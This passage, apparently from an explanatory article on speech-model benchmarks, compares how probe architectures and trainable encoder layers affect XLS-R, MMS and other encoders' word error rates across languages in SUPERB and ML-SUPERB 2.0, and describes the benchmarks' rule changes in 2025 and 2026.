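| Probe | XLS-R: average | MMS: average | XLS-R: worst language | MMS: worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 6.3M parameters | 24.8 ± 12.1 | 24.7 ± 12.3 | 75.1 | 67.6 |
| Transformer | 20.7 ± 10.8 | 21.0 ± 11.2 | 68.0 | 67.4 |
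| Conformer | 22.9 ± 12.8 | 22.7 ± 14.2 | 86.9 | 94.6 |
| E-Branchformer | 18.2 ± 10.6 | 20.4 ± 10.6 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| Transformer with decoder | 19.2 ± 11.9 | 18.8 ± 11.8 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| Conformer with decoder | 23.9 ± 19.1 | 23.8 ± 16.7 | 102.9 | 106.1 |
| E-Branchformer with decoder | 16.9 ± 10.7 | 16.6 ± 11.8 | 63.8 | 69.8 |

XLS-R does better with two of the seven probes and MMS with the other five. Shi and colleagues take this as further evidence that rankings depend on the probe, but the evidence is fairly weak because six of the seven gaps are at most 0.4 points. With the remaining probe, the E-Branchformer without a decoder, XLS-R leads by 2.2 points.

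The choice of encoder layers to train makes a much bigger difference. With the original probe's architecture, MMS leads by 3.0 points when training also adjusts six middle layers of the encoder (15.5% versus 18.5%). When training adjusts the whole encoder, XLS-R leads by 11.6 points (15.8% versus 27.4%).

Larger probes also need enough data. The benchmark sets aside 20 more languages with only five training recordings each. On these, the original probe on MMS has an error rate of 31.0%, and none of the six larger probes does better.

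### Do the gaps between languages depend on the probe?

Shi and colleagues report averages and extremes for each probe rather than a score for every language, but their figures still show that some gaps change considerably. With MMS and the Transformer with a decoder, no language has an error rate above 73.1%. With the Conformer with a decoder, the worst language reaches 106.1%, so its rate rose by at least 33.0 points. The average rose by only 5.0 points, so the change of probe raised this language's rate relative to the average by at least 28 points.

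The clearest comparison of two named languages comes from Zaiem and colleagues, who ran Welsh and Basque with both the LSTM and the small dense probe. They do not discuss the gap between the languages, but it can be calculated from their scores. This is the Welsh word error rate minus the Basque one, in points:

| Encoder | LSTM | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|
| DistilHuBERT | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 3.2 | 2.6 |
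| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 7.4 | −3.0 |
| HuBERT Base | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| HuBERT Large | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| WavLM Base+ | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| WavLM Large | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| data2vec Base | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| data2vec Large | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.1 |

Switching from the LSTM to the dense probe hardly changes the average gap between Welsh and Basque error rates, and Basque is easier for eight of the nine encoders with either probe. But the gap changes a great deal for individual encoders. With wav2vec 2.0 Large, the error rate rises by 30.0 points in Welsh and 40.5 in Basque, which makes Basque the harder language. With HuBERT Large, the error rate rises more in Welsh than in Basque, and the gap more than doubles.

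None of these figures isolates how well an encoder represents a language, because the amount of training data also varies. The Basque training set has 15.8 hours of speech and the Welsh one has 11. The source of the recordings can matter even more. In the best configuration of ML-SUPERB 2.0, the error rate for Urdu is 21.8% on one dataset and 56.9% on another. This 35-point difference is about three times the standard deviation between languages.

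### The rules in 2025 and 2026

SUPERB itself seems to have kept its prescribed probes. *Efficient Training of Self-Supervised Speech Foundation Models on a Compute Budget* (2024) still follows the original protocol, with a frozen encoder and a search over learning rates for each task. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025), a catalogue of speech benchmarks, describes SUPERB as a test of frozen models. SUPERB does not appear to have revised its rules on classifiers in 2026.

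The multilingual benchmark has changed more. The Interspeech conference announced its 2025 competition as "fully unconstrained". In *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025) let entrants use any data, pretrained model and architecture, and tested their systems on 149 languages and 93 language varieties. Three teams submitted five systems, all of which beat the organisers' baselines. According to ML-SUPERB's *challenge overview*, earlier competitions evaluated representations, while this one aimed to improve complete recognition systems.

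*TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Alumäe and Fedorchenko, 2025) describes an entry that chose among three speech recognition models for each language instead of using one model for all of them. The choice was based on the available training data and on performance on held-out recordings. This suits users who want the best transcript in their own language, but a difference between two languages could then come from the model, its training or the language itself.

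*Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* avoids the choice of probe in another way. Its 180 tasks are for models that follow instructions, so nobody trains a classifier for each task. The scores measure how well a model follows instructions, so a model could fail a task even if a probe could find the answer in its representations.
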